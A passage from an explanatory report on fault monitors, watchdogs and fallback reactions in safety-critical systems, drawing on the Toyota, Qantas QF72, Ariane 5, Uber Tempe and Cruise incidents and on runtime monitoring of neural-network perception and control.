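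NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) also describes a shared converter, and adds that the monitor chip did not repeat the main processor's calculations. However, the designers had set the two pedal signals 0.8 volts apart. To pass as a real pedal movement, a fault in the input block would have had to change both signals while keeping roughly the right gap between them. The voltage gap makes an undetected fault less likely, but it doesn't make the inputs independent.

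### What NASA, the jury and the critics concluded

NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to strong electromagnetic interference. They could think of two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code. In the first, two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors would imitate a real command. In the second, the main processor would malfunction and open the throttle while still running the engine properly, resetting the watchdog and passing the monitor chip's checks. They found no sign of the electrical faults in the cars they examined, and no path through the code that led to the malfunction.

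NASA judged the electronics an unlikely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had reported. Complaints had risen with publicity, but not consistently with the introduction of the electronic throttle. The Secretary of Transportation announced that there was no electronic cause. NASA was more cautious. No reasonable amount of testing or analysis could show that such a complex system had no errors, so NASA explicitly declined to vindicate it.

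NASA and the plaintiffs' experts also disagree about what kicked the watchdog. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation Appendix C* states that the lowest-priority task did, whereas Barr and Koopman say a timer interrupt did. Barr's team had more time with the code, and the idle task, which normally has the lowest priority, is among the 15 whose deaths went undetected. But even the design NASA describes would probably have missed the death of Task X, since a dead task leaves the lowest-priority task more time to kick the watchdog.

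Koopman also disputes NASA's statement that the processors had circuits to correct flipped bits in memory. He says the main processor's memory in the 2005 car had no such circuits, and that Toyota had apparently told NASA otherwise.

The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and to Schwarz's estate. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. It had blamed the driver for the crash, and Koopman wrote in 2014 that it still denied any flaw in the throttle system. Toyota's own expert testified that no realistic fault explained the crash, and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic fault. (In March 2014 Toyota also agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation, but that case was only about floor mats and sticking pedals.)

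Critics have attacked the experts' account of the crash. One engineer, whose company has since worked for several carmakers, went through the published testimony and considered where the driver's foot could have been when Task X died:

- On the accelerator: when the driver then pressed the brake, the brake echo check would have closed the throttle about 0.2 seconds later.
- On the brake: the driver had already released the accelerator, so Task X, which ran many times a second, would have set the throttle to idle before it died.
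- On neither pedal: the throttle would again have been at idle, except in a very short interval after the driver released the accelerator.

In all three cases, the brakes should have stopped the car. The critic also points out that the brake echo check worked as designed in every test Barr discussed in court.

Barr's theory could still be correct despite this argument if something also corrupted the stored throttle angle, or if other tasks died together with Task X. Barr considered both possible, and testified that a single event could kill the task and open the throttle. But Barr could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and explained that restarting the car erases the evidence. The plaintiffs relied partly on other evidence, such as 150 feet of skid marks, which they took to mean that the throttle was open while Bookout braked. Because this was a civil case, they only had to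 convince the jury that their explanation was more likely than not.

The evidence about the design is much stronger than the evidence about what caused the Oklahoma crash. If Barr read the code correctly, Toyota put the fail-safes in the same task whose failure they needed to handle, and added a watchdog that would not detect that failure. That is bad design even if a driver's mistake caused the crash.

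### The Qantas upset of 2008

Separate sensors do not help if the software that combines their readings has a flaw. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising when one of the three units that measured its motion and the air around it began to send false spikes. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) reports that the flight control computers pitched the aircraft's nose down two minutes later.

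The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A milder dive followed nearly three minutes later. In all, 119 of the 315 people on board were injured.

The computers acted to prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The computers provide this protection even when the pilots have switched off the autopilot, according to an ATSB briefing quoted in the forum thread *Qantas A330 Emergency Landing in Learmonth*. The false angle readings resembled the start of a stall, so a protective system caused the injuries.

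With three units on board, the primary flight control computers should have been able to tolerate one faulty unit. When one angle jumped away from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of the live readings. This handled a single short spike, but if another arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as valid. All three computers used this method, so having three gave no protection against its flaw.

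The faulty unit did not damage the other two, so in that sense the boundaries between the regions held, but it did harm by sending false data across them. Koopman advises that in this situation a region should not trust data from another region. Here, the computers' method for deciding what to trust was itself at fault.

Testing would have been very unlikely to reveal the problem. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, according to the ATSB report quoted in Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. A single test aircraft flying continuously would need about 3,200 years to cover that many hours. Airbus redesigned how the angles were handled, but investigators never found what triggered the spikes.

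### Heartbeats and overrides

A heartbeat is a regular signal that one computer sends another to show that it is still running, much like the kick a program sends a watchdog timer. In some designs for self-driving vehicles, the unverified driving program tests itself and sends a heartbeat, and a safety monitor takes over if the heartbeat stops. This protects the passengers only if the program stops sending heartbeats whenever something goes wrong. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, by Koopman and two colleagues, warns that a timer interrupt can keep sending heartbeats after large parts of the program have crashed. Some designers also have the monitor supervise a health check of the program, but passing shows at most that the program is working as designed, and nobody has verified that the design is safe.

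The risk is greater still if the program can override the monitor, as in the vehicles whose driving program could mark a narrow alley as safe. A single fault could then make the program both steer towards a wall and mark the way as clear.

A monitor that covers only some dangers has a similar but less obvious weakness. Suppose a monitor checks the distance to obstacles but not whether the car is taking a bend too fast. Safe speed in bends then depends entirely on the driving program, so developers are wrong to treat that program as unimportant for safety.

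Engineers can look for such mistakes with Koopman and colleagues' test, which is to assume that the unverified program is malicious and knows the design. The assumption is useful even when nobody suspects sabotage, because a fault can do anything inside its region, and engineers who imagine an enemy don't have to guess what the fault will do.

| Design | What a malicious primary component could do | Result |
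|---|---|---|
| Microwave oven whose monitor has its own door switch and can cut the power | Try to heat with the door open, until the monitor cuts the power | Passes |
| The same oven, but the program tells the monitor whether the door is open | Report a closed door | Fails |
| The Camry's main processor, as Barr describes it | Open the throttle, skip the fail-safes, echo the brake correctly and keep kicking the watchdog | Fails |
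| An F-16 with Auto GCAS, where the pilot is the primary controller | Switch the system off and dive into the ground | Fails |

The F-16 shows that a design can fail the test and still be worth having. Its developers chose to let the pilot override the monitor, but the monitor can still act when the pilot has passed out, because an unconscious pilot can't press the override. Koopman and colleagues allow this kind of argument, but only with strong evidence that the worst case will not happen. There is a century of experience with how pilots crash aircraft, but no such record for a new driving program.

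### When the program really is malicious

Any device connected to the internet may be attacked. An attacker who takes over its software has good reason to keep the watchdog from triggering a reset, which might remove the attacker's program or start an update that does.

Ordinary watchdogs are designed to make an accidental kick unlikely, but they don't check who sends it, so an attacker can easily fake one. Suppose a kick consists of two particular bytes in sequence. A crashed program that wrote two random bytes would match them once in 65,536 tries, but an attacker can copy them from the device's own code. That code also includes the calculation a question-and-answer watchdog expects, so the attacker can produce the right answers. With the check-in scheme, the attacker can mark every task as having reported.

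An authenticated watchdog resets the device unless a remote computer vouches for it. Xu and colleagues (2019) built one into a system called Cider, described in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*. It is meant for organisations that run large numbers of similar devices, such as traffic sensors, and would otherwise have to send technicians to repair each one after an attack. The basic scheme works like this:

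1. When the device starts, a small protected program runs first and sets the countdown. No software that runs later can stop it.
2. The watchdog produces a fresh random number, and the device's ordinary software passes it on to the organisation's server.
3. If the server still trusts the device, it sends back a ticket that contains the number and carries an electronic signature.
4. The watchdog checks the signature and the number, then extends the countdown.
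5. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the watchdog resets the device. The protected program then contacts the server and can install clean software before anything else runs.

An attacker who controls the ordinary software can deliver tickets but cannot forge them, because the signing key is on the server. An old ticket does not work either, since it contains the wrong number. Step 5 matters because the attacker may have changed the software in permanent storage, and a reset alone would load the altered version again. The protected program must therefore be stored where the ordinary software cannot change it.

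Xu and colleagues built Cider on three small computers, from a cheap microcontroller to a more powerful board, and found that it generally slowed them down very little. Its main drawback is that the watchdog has to check signatures, so the trusted part of the device is much larger than a simple counter, and any mistake in it may let an attacker through.

The device also comes to depend on its network connection. If each ticket lasts 12 hours, a 13-hour outage will reset every device, including the healthy ones. With one-hour tickets, an outage of just over an hour is enough. But longer tickets help the attacker. With 12-hour tickets, an attacker can remain in control for up to 12 hours after the operator notices the attack and stops issuing them. Until someone notices, the server keeps issuing tickets to the compromised device.

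The server is also a new common cause of failure. Anyone who steals its signing key can keep compromised devices running indefinitely, and anyone who takes over the server may be able to install their own software on all the devices at once. Even an attacker who can only block the network can force resets. A traffic sensor can restart without hurting anyone, but resetting a ventilator would be dangerous.

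## When does a monitor notice the fault and still not prevent the harm?

Detecting a fault prevents harm only if a suitable reaction follows in time. Investigators have described three accidents in which computers detected a problem and reacted as designed, but the reaction either caused the harm or came too late to prevent it.

### Ariane 5: the wrong reaction

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket swerved, broke up and exploded about 37 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, with identical hardware and software.

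1. Both units had to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, which caused an exception, a signal that the processor could not carry out an instruction.
2. The specification told a unit how to react to any exception: report a failure, save a record and shut down the processor. The backup unit did this first.
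3. The active unit did the same one cycle later, a cycle being 72 milliseconds.
4. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the air tore off its boosters.

The number came from a calculation that aligns the units before lift-off and has no use afterwards. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could resume an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the engineers left the software as it was. They had found seven variables that could cause such an exception but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor. They believed the other three could not get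 too large, but never checked this against the flight path of Ariane 5, which built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4.

Ignoring the exception would have done no harm. The shutdown rule came from a habit of planning only for random hardware failures, which usually affect one unit and leave the other working, whereas a programming mistake stops both. A restart could not have helped either, because a unit cannot easily recalculate its orientation in mid-flight.

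The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board suggested that the inertial reference units could have kept supplying their best estimates. That is not always safe, since people on the Qantas A330 were injured because a faulty unit kept sending data. But a rule that the last working unit must never shut itself down would probably have saved the Ariane 5 flight, and would still have let the backup take over from a broken unit.

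### Tempe: the reaction that waited

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

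| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 44 to 45 mph | The classification keeps changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software predicts a collision, and "action suppression" begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
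| 0.02 | 39 mph | The employee takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road.

Action suppression was a one-second pause before any emergency braking. Uber had added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the danger and looked for another path, and the employee could take over. But the car did not alert her until the pause ended. By then the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

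Even without the pause, the software detected the emergency too late for its own braking to prevent the collision. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s², after a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 24. To stop completely, the car would have had to start reacting about 1.7 seconds before impact. The software also limited how quickly its braking could build up, and under that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph.

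The car, a Volvo, had factory-installed emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The factory system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations, mostly because slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. These results assume perfect sensors, but even a less reliable second system would have been better than none.

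The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone, including five of the last six seconds. People who supervise automation tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB also criticised Uber for relying on her without guarding against this. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system switched on, let its own software brake hard to reduce the force of a collision, and stopped discarding the tracking record.

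### How rare a false alarm has to be

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, because a monitor that runs all day has many chances to be wrong. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the monitor intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make 360 needless emergency stops a day.

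If each car meets a real emergency once in 10,000 hours, there are 360 false alarms for every real one. A supervisor who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99 percent of the time. For false alarms to be no more common than real ones, the monitor could raise at most one false alarm in every 360 million checks.

Needless stops can also hurt people. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Drivers rear-end ordinary cars too, so needless braking may explain only some of the 25. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles because it could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up from behind. The recall notice, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), warns that such braking can increase the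 risk of a crash.

Operators who face this many false alarms can switch the monitor off, make it less sensitive, or have it wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce them to about one every 3,000 years of driving. But the cause of the first alarm, such as a reflection on a wet road, is often still there at the next check, a tenth of a second later. The table assumes a new false alarm starts every 28 hours and has a 50 percent chance of lasting from each check to the next.

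| Alarms in a row required | Time between needless stops | Added delay | Distance travelled at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 hours | none | none |
| 2 | 56 hours | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| 5 | 444 hours | 0.4 s | 8 m |
| 10 | about 14,000 hours | 0.9 s | 18 m |

The last row is close to Uber's one-second pause. A pause that long makes the monitor tolerable, but it adds 18 metres to the 37 the car needed to brake to a stop from this speed.

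A better compromise is to react more strongly as the evidence gets stronger. The car could brake gently at the first alarm and fully at the tenth. Slowing by 2 m/s every second during the wait would recover about a third of the 18 metres, and a driver behind would have little trouble reacting. Alerting the supervisor would be even less disruptive. In Tempe, though, an alert at the start of the pause would have left her only 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and act.

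### Cruise: the fallback that did harm

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, since a car standing in traffic may cause another one. According to Cruise's recall filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it commanded the car to pull over instead of staying where it was.

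Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the woman had fallen out of view of the car's object-detecting lidar, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent also found that the software had the car's location wrong. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little reason to pull over.

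The software detected the collision, and the brakes and steering worked, but it chose the wrong one of two reactions, each safe in some situations and dangerous in others. The right choice depended on what the car had hit and where it was, and the software was wrong about both. A backup controller that only brakes, as in the earlier example, avoids this problem because its response doesn't depend on what is under the car. But it will sometimes leave the car stopped in a dangerous place.

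Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. By then, California had suspended the company's permit to operate without drivers, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. A law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with another California regulator found that company leaders already knew about the dragging. They had planned to show officials the full video and rely on it to reveal what happened, but poor internet connections probably disrupted several of the showings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

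### Machines that cannot stop

A car can stop when its monitor detects a fault, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, so its computers must keep it flying until it lands. A rocket near its launch pad can only destroy itself before it reaches a town. This worked on Ariane 5, and the debris fell on about 12 square kilometres of mostly swamp and savanna.

Repeating the last command is not safe for such machines either. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) simulated a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that kept using an old command whenever its computer took too long to calculate a new one. In one test with weakened motors, 13 late commands out of 178, during a sudden manoeuvre, were enough to make it fail.

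A walking robot falls over if it freezes mid-step. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a monitor hands control of a two-legged robot to a balancing program when a fall looks likely. Under the hardest pushes, the monitor predicted a fall with high confidence 0.58 seconds, on average, before the robot's body hit the ground. That may be enough time for the robot to fall less harmfully, which is the most a monitor can achieve once balance is lost.

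The alternative is to pay for a fail-operational design. Two computers that check each other have to stop when they disagree, so the machine needs a second pair to take over. The second pair also needs a different program, because otherwise the same programming mistake could stop both pairs, as one stopped both units on Ariane 5.

The table gives rough costs for 10,000 machines, assuming $1,000 for each computer and $5 million to develop each program.

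| Design | Computers per machine | Programs | What it can survive | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair that compares results | 2 | 1 | No fault; it stops | $25 million |
| Two pairs with the same program | 4 | 1 | A broken computer | $45 million |
| Two pairs with different programs | 4 | 2 | A broken computer or a mistake in one program | $50 million |

Most of the extra cost is hardware for a mass-produced machine, but for a fleet of ten rockets the computers would cost almost nothing compared with the second program, which would nearly double the total. Even then the protection is incomplete, because spare computers remain vulnerable to design faults they share, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, and Knight and Leveson's students showed how easily programmers working separately make the same mistake.

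### Deadlines for recovery

Every fallback has a deadline, the last moment at which it can still keep the system safe. For a car approaching a wall, the deadline is the moment it leaves the recovery region. *RISK* (2026), a method for auditing industrial plants against attacks, looks for cases where the detector and the recovery procedure both work as intended but the alarm comes too late for the plant to recover. It judges whether recovery is possible with the procedure the plant already has, even if a better one exists. It also counts an emergency shutdown as a failed recovery, although a shutdown may prevent an explosion.

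A monitor can intervene later if its fallback is stronger. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, requires the backup controller to be able to act more forcefully than the controller it replaces, because otherwise it cannot undo what that controller has done. Uber's software instead limited braking to 7 m/s², although the police calculated that the car could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road.

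*RESCUE* (2026) measured such deadlines for a robot arm by restarting 66 failed attempts from each of their saved points. In only 14 of the attempts, the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding from at least one point by carrying on. With a scripted recovery movement, that rose to 33. The last such point typically came at step 44 of a possible 220 for carrying on and step 64 for the recovery movement. The monitors' alarms often came after the last recoverable point, so their ability to predict failure is a poor guide to how many failures they could prevent.

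Even an early warning may not help if the correction comes at the wrong stage. In simulations for *RAYA* (2026), quadrotors with an ordinary controller survived severe disturbances in 34.2 percent of trials. Adding a filter that corrected each command after the controller had chosen it raised this only to 34.5 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. When the controller itself took the danger into account and stopped following the planned path sooner, about 41 percent survived.

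The opposite mistake is to intervene too soon. Some controllers adapt to damage while running. Suppose a spacecraft's thruster pushes opposite to the commanded direction. An adaptive controller takes a few moments to detect this, and meanwhile the spacecraft turns the wrong way. If a monitor takes over at the first wrong turn and keeps control, the controller can't adapt and correct the turn.

Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, demonstrated this problem in a detailed spacecraft simulation. The adaptive controller recovered from 97.8 percent of reversed-actuator faults, while a conventional controller that did not allow for faults recovered from none. But a monitor that latched the spacecraft into a safe mode could prevent even the adaptive controller from recovering. Shojaei's remedy is a recovery-deadline certificate, a statistical limit on how long a successful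 recovery should take, so that the monitor takes the adaptation into account when deciding whether to step in. This left the controller in charge 94.5 percent of the time, and the monitor still caught cases in which the controller did not recover.

The certificate uses a method called split conformal prediction, which works roughly like this:

1. Engineers simulate 99 faults from which the controller recovers, and record how long each recovery takes.
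2. They sort the times from shortest to longest and take the 95th as the deadline. Suppose it is 12 seconds.
3. If the next recovery comes from the same mix of cases, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. It therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of taking no more than 12 seconds.
4. A controller that still hasn't recovered after 12 seconds has probably failed, so the monitor takes over.

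This guarantee doesn't require understanding how the controller works, but it holds only for faults similar to the simulated ones. Shojaei's controller recovered from faults outside the range it had trained on only 57 to 67 percent of the time, even after retraining. A deadline based on familiar faults may be wrong for these.

The certificate also describes how long recovery takes, not how long the spacecraft can wait. If the spacecraft will be spinning too fast for the backup controller after 10 seconds, a 12-second deadline is too long. A watchdog's timeout has to fit between the same two limits. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) calculates the second limit, which is how long a safe switch to the recovery mode will remain possible. Engineers need both numbers, and if recovery takes longer than the spacecraft can wait, they have to find a faster controller or a stronger backup.

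### Harm that no reset can undo

A reset restores a computer's memory, but it doesn't reverse physical effects that have already occurred. Clementine's computer worked again after its hardware reset, but the spacecraft had already burned its fuel.

Designers can program a monitor to favour the reaction that is easier to reverse when it cannot determine what has happened. If the Cruise robotaxi had stayed where it was, a person could have looked at the scene and moved it later. The Ariane unit could have kept running and still shut down a second later, but once it had shut down, it could not restart during the flight. Staying put can also lead to irreversible harm, though, because a car stopped on a motorway may be hit again.

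Some commands do all their harm at once, such as one that fires the explosive bolts between two stages of a rocket. Even a fast reaction afterwards cannot prevent that harm, so the monitor has to check these commands before they take effect, just as the payment monitor holds back a payment until the log entry exists.

Some harm builds up gradually, so a quick reaction can keep it small. Suppose a fault makes a hospital pump deliver 10 millilitres of a drug per minute, and the patient can tolerate 2 millilitres. A monitor that checks the flow every 10 seconds and needs one second to close a valve lets through at most 1.8 millilitres. If the hospital makes the monitor wait for three bad readings in a row to reduce false alarms, the worst case rises to 5.2 millilitres. Filling the pump with only 2 millilitres at a time would protect the patient even if the monitor never reacted, but a nurse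 would have to refill it more often.

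## Can a monitor make a neural network safe to use?

A training program adjusts a huge set of numbers in a neural network until the network's outputs fit the examples. Those numbers determine how the network behaves, and no line of code in it describes, for example, what a runway looks like. Engineers call a part trained this way a learned component.

Neural networks fit badly with the aviation software standard DO-178C, which requires evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. Testers look for code that no test has executed, because it may do something nobody asked for. In a neural network they find almost none, since processing a single image executes practically all of the code. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adds that developers cannot trace anything in a network's source code back to a requirement. Mathematical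 verification of networks often gives only relatively weak guarantees, according to *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*.

Cofer's answer is to accept that the network may contain surprises and build a monitor around it that keeps them from affecting safety.

### Learned controllers

Monitoring a neural network works best when the network only chooses commands, because a Simplex-style monitor can then check the machine's state regardless of which program is in control.

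In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested a monitor on a simulated F-16. The primary controller had learned by trial and error to set the throttle to hold a commanded airspeed. In normal conditions, the speed had to stay within 5 percent of the command during the last ten seconds of a one-minute run.

The monitor uses a linear formula to predict the next airspeed from the current speed, engine power and throttle setting. It extends the prediction six steps, or 0.6 seconds, ahead and adds a margin for error. It then chooses a throttle setting that meets the requirement even at the edge of the margin, or the least bad setting if none does. Beirami and Islam compared the monitor with the network alone and with a filter that only limits how fast the throttle can change.

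| Conditions | Network alone | With simple filter | With predicting monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 5% tolerance | 20 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Moderate disturbances, 3% tolerance | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Severe disturbances, 2% tolerance | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The severe runs combined a different aerodynamic model, a capped throttle, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change in the commanded speed. The monitor probably did outperform the unprotected network, but there were so few runs that its lead over the simple filter could be chance. With the monitor, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds instead of 2.3 to settle at a new commanded speed in normal conditions. The simulation tracked airspeed and engine power and held everything else about the aircraft fixed, so it is much less realistic than a flight test.

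### A camera network that steers an aircraft

Perception is harder to monitor than control, but for some perception tasks, another instrument can measure the same thing. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, relied on this in a demonstration with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the demonstration, which used a taxiing system from Boeing.

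A neural network looks at camera images and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway. The steering follows this estimate. The monitoring system has to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it needlessly, since a stationary aircraft blocks the runway. Three conventional monitors make their own estimates of the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline:

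| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |

Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. After a minute, a sideways error of 0.1 m/s in the GPS velocity puts the GPS estimate 6 metres off, and an error of 0.01 m/s² in the acceleration puts the inertial estimate 18 metres off. The vision monitor therefore corrects the GPS position whenever it has a good view of the line, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two.

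A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. A second component, the contingency manager, then commands the aircraft to keep normal speed, slow down or halt, based on its current position and where it would stop if it braked. Suppose the aircraft is heading 5 degrees away from the line at 10 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop and drifts about 2.2 metres sideways. At half the speed, it needs a quarter of the distance and drifts only about half a metre. Slowing down also gives the network time to recover and the monitors' confidence time to rise, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

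A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. The system uses it only to help decide when to resume after a slowdown or stop. This role suits a less trustworthy monitor, because the other three can still intervene if it lets the aircraft resume too soon.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code matched the specifications. They then tested the whole design with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that in the demonstration runs the monitoring system slowed or halted the aircraft and kept it safe. These were before-and-after demonstrations and do not provide a failure rate.

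The safety argument also relied on the sensors, the camera's calibration, the braking figures and a database of runways, none of which the proofs covered. If the database put the centreline ten metres from its true position, the GPS monitor would guide the aircraft to the wrong place, and a proof of the manager's code would not reveal the error. If the network and the vision monitor shared a camera, a dirty lens could cause errors in both at once.

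Three other instruments can estimate the aircraft's position, but Cofer says it still needs the network for accuracy and performance. The monitor has an easier task than the network, because keeping the wheels on the pavement may require a position estimate good to a few metres, whereas following a painted line takes much more precision.

### When no other instrument knows the answer

A GPS receiver cannot detect a pedestrian stepping into the road, and engineers train a network to identify pedestrians in images because they cannot write down a rule that does it. A monitor on the brakes offers little help if it gets its list of obstacles from the same network. When the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor calculates a safe stopping distance to the next obstacle on the list instead.

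An independent sensor can sometimes solve part of the problem. In certified control, for example, lidar can show that something solid is in the way without identifying it. But many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). Rules about the network's internal values don't help engineers much either, because a limit on the output of one artificial neuron has no clear meaning for safety. Cofer raises the same difficulty as an open problem, asking whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

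Many researchers have settled for a different kind of monitor, which estimates whether the network can be trusted on a particular image. Some of these monitors check whether the input resembles the training data. Others check the output, or the internal values that led to it, for signs of a mistake.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs rest on the idea that a network does well on data like its training data and badly on anything else. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this confuses familiarity with correctness, since a network can be wrong about a familiar kind of image and right about an unfamiliar one.

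Guérin and colleagues show this by brightening ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles. The network labelled 93.7 percent of the originals correctly, but only 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent at three increasing levels of brightness. Nobody can say at which level the pictures become "unfamiliar". If a detector rejected every brightened picture, it would reject about four correct answers for every mistake it caught at the first level.

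They then simulated a perfect detector, one that never misjudged whether an image was unfamiliar. They could do this because they already knew which images were unfamiliar. They combined three sets of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar ones and ran two types of network on each combination, which made 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar images fell into three groups, which were new objects, altered images such as blurred ones, and images that an attacker had subtly changed to fool the network. Even for new objects, where the network cannot be right, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases, and it did worse on the other two groups.

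A detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss a much larger share of the network's errors in service, where such inputs are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the network gets half of these and 5 percent of the others wrong. It makes 50 errors on unfamiliar images and 495 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch 50 of the 545 errors, or about 9 percent.

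Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best at spotting unfamiliar inputs were not always the best at spotting errors. They recommend testing directly how well monitors spot errors, which is easy with labelled images.

A further problem is that many real detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) examines popular detectors that use a classifier's confidence or its internal features. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. If an aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may confidently call it a cat. Conversely, low confidence may only mean that a familiar image is ambiguous.

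In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a detector based on the network's features to see whether it could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. They scored the detector by how often it ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random image of a known kind. It scored 0.537, and guessing would score 0.5. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. They argue that larger networks and more training data do not remove the problem, because the network is still learning a task other than detecting unfamiliar images.

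The two criticisms partly offset each other. A detector that responds to the network's uncertainty may be poor at recognising unfamiliar images but still useful for catching errors. Dario and colleagues therefore classify such detectors as monitors of the network, and reserve the word "unfamiliar" for monitors that use only the input.

### Three monitors for one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tried three complementary monitors on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

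- A monitor of operating conditions uses position and orientation data to check whether the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example less than 3 nautical miles out and rolled by no more than 10 degrees.
- A familiarity monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
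- An internal monitor records the range of values in the network's last layer when its detections are right, and rejects a result if the values fall outside that range.

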